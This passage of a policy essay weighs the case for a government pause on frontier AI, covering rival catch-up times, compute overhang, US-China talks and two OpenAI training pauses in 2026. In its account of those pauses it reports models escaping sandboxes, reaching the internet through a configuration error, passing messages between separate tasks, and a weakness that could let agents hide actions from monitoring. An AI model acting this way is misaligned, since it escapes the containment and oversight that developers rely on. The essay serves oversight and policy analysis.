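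| Half as fast | 8 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| A quarter as fast | 16 months | 28 months | 56 months |

The European Union took two years to start enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. If the United States paused for that long, a rival seven months behind would catch up unless the United States slowed it to less than a third of its former pace. Stricter export controls alone probably wouldn't slow China that much, given how many chips it already has and makes.

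A pause might also slow Chinese developers by leaving them no new American models to learn from. Alexander noted in 2023 that China had so far mostly copied American advances. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers, which they could use to train their own models. During a pause, such companies would have to do more of the work themselves. They would still reach the existing frontier, but might not go far beyond it.

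Even if China caught up during a pause, American companies that had kept buying chips could pull ahead again, because they could resume with several times as much compute as before. The overhang that makes ending a pause dangerous therefore also protects the leader's position, and critics who warn about both the overhang and a lost lead should not give both objections full weight. But the overhang protects the leader only if the leader uses it to make a sudden jump, which a careful regulator would want to prevent. In an email that Alexander published, Zach Stein-Perlman described the worst version, in which the United States notices that China is catching up, ends the pause early and releases the whole overhang at once.

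Open-weight models could also undermine a pause. If a foreign company released one as capable as the models the pause was holding back, Americans could download it while the regulator was still hiring staff. The government could forbid companies to offer it to customers, but couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded. The pause would then restrain American developers without keeping those abilities from the public.

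Alexander proposes negotiating first and signing only if enough countries join. If they don't, he would accept a weaker pause, short enough to keep the country from falling behind. If its rivals are seven months behind, such a pause could give an agency time to hire its first examiners and run trial reviews, but probably not to write final rules.

### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement with China would remove most of this time limit. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, took a small step toward one in September 2026, when their governments set up a dialogue on AI that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

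The United States and China didn't agree on a name for their AI talks. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", since Trump dislikes the word "AI", while the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue". Both governments say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

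On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen the following week, and officials expected them to meet again in Miami in December. Bessent also warned that the two countries would keep competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

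None of these announced aims would limit training or let inspectors into data centres. The shared work on testing could still help a later agreement, because two regulators that use the same tests can more easily trust each other's results. An incident channel could also keep an accident from looking like an attack. But a government that started a pause now, in the hope that China would follow, would have no commitment from China.

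### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026. These pauses were far smaller than anything a government would impose, but they show how a conditional pause can end.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI decided when to resume, and no law required anyone else to agree.

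The September pause was broader. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and using them internally with tools. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had better safeguards.

OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and passed messages between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI repaired the faults, tightened its network security and improved its monitoring. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a new approach in which models train in offline environments behind several layers of isolation.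 The company resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

This was a sensible way to end a pause. OpenAI had a specific fault to fix and tested the repairs by attacking them, which is much better than waiting for a set date. An agency could use similar exercises to check whether a laboratory was ready to train a dangerous model. But the tests covered only containment, so they couldn't show whether the models would behave well if they got out.

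The problem was that OpenAI judged the result itself. It chose the tests, decided that it had passed and announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and the research group Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

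OpenAI proposed stricter rules than it followed. On 28 September, during the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring a safety case before frontier training continues. OpenAI was still working on a framework for these safety cases when it resumed training three days later.

The September pause also set OpenAI back very little. At Larsen's rates, effective compute grows by about 7% in 11 days, so the pause created almost no overhang, and no competitor could have closed a gap of several months in that time. OpenAI had no strong reason to cheat or to end the pause early. A government pause of a year or more would put every developer under much greater pressure, so someone other than the developers should decide when it ends. A statute could require an outside evaluator to confirm the repairs and the regulator to announce the restart before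 training resumes.
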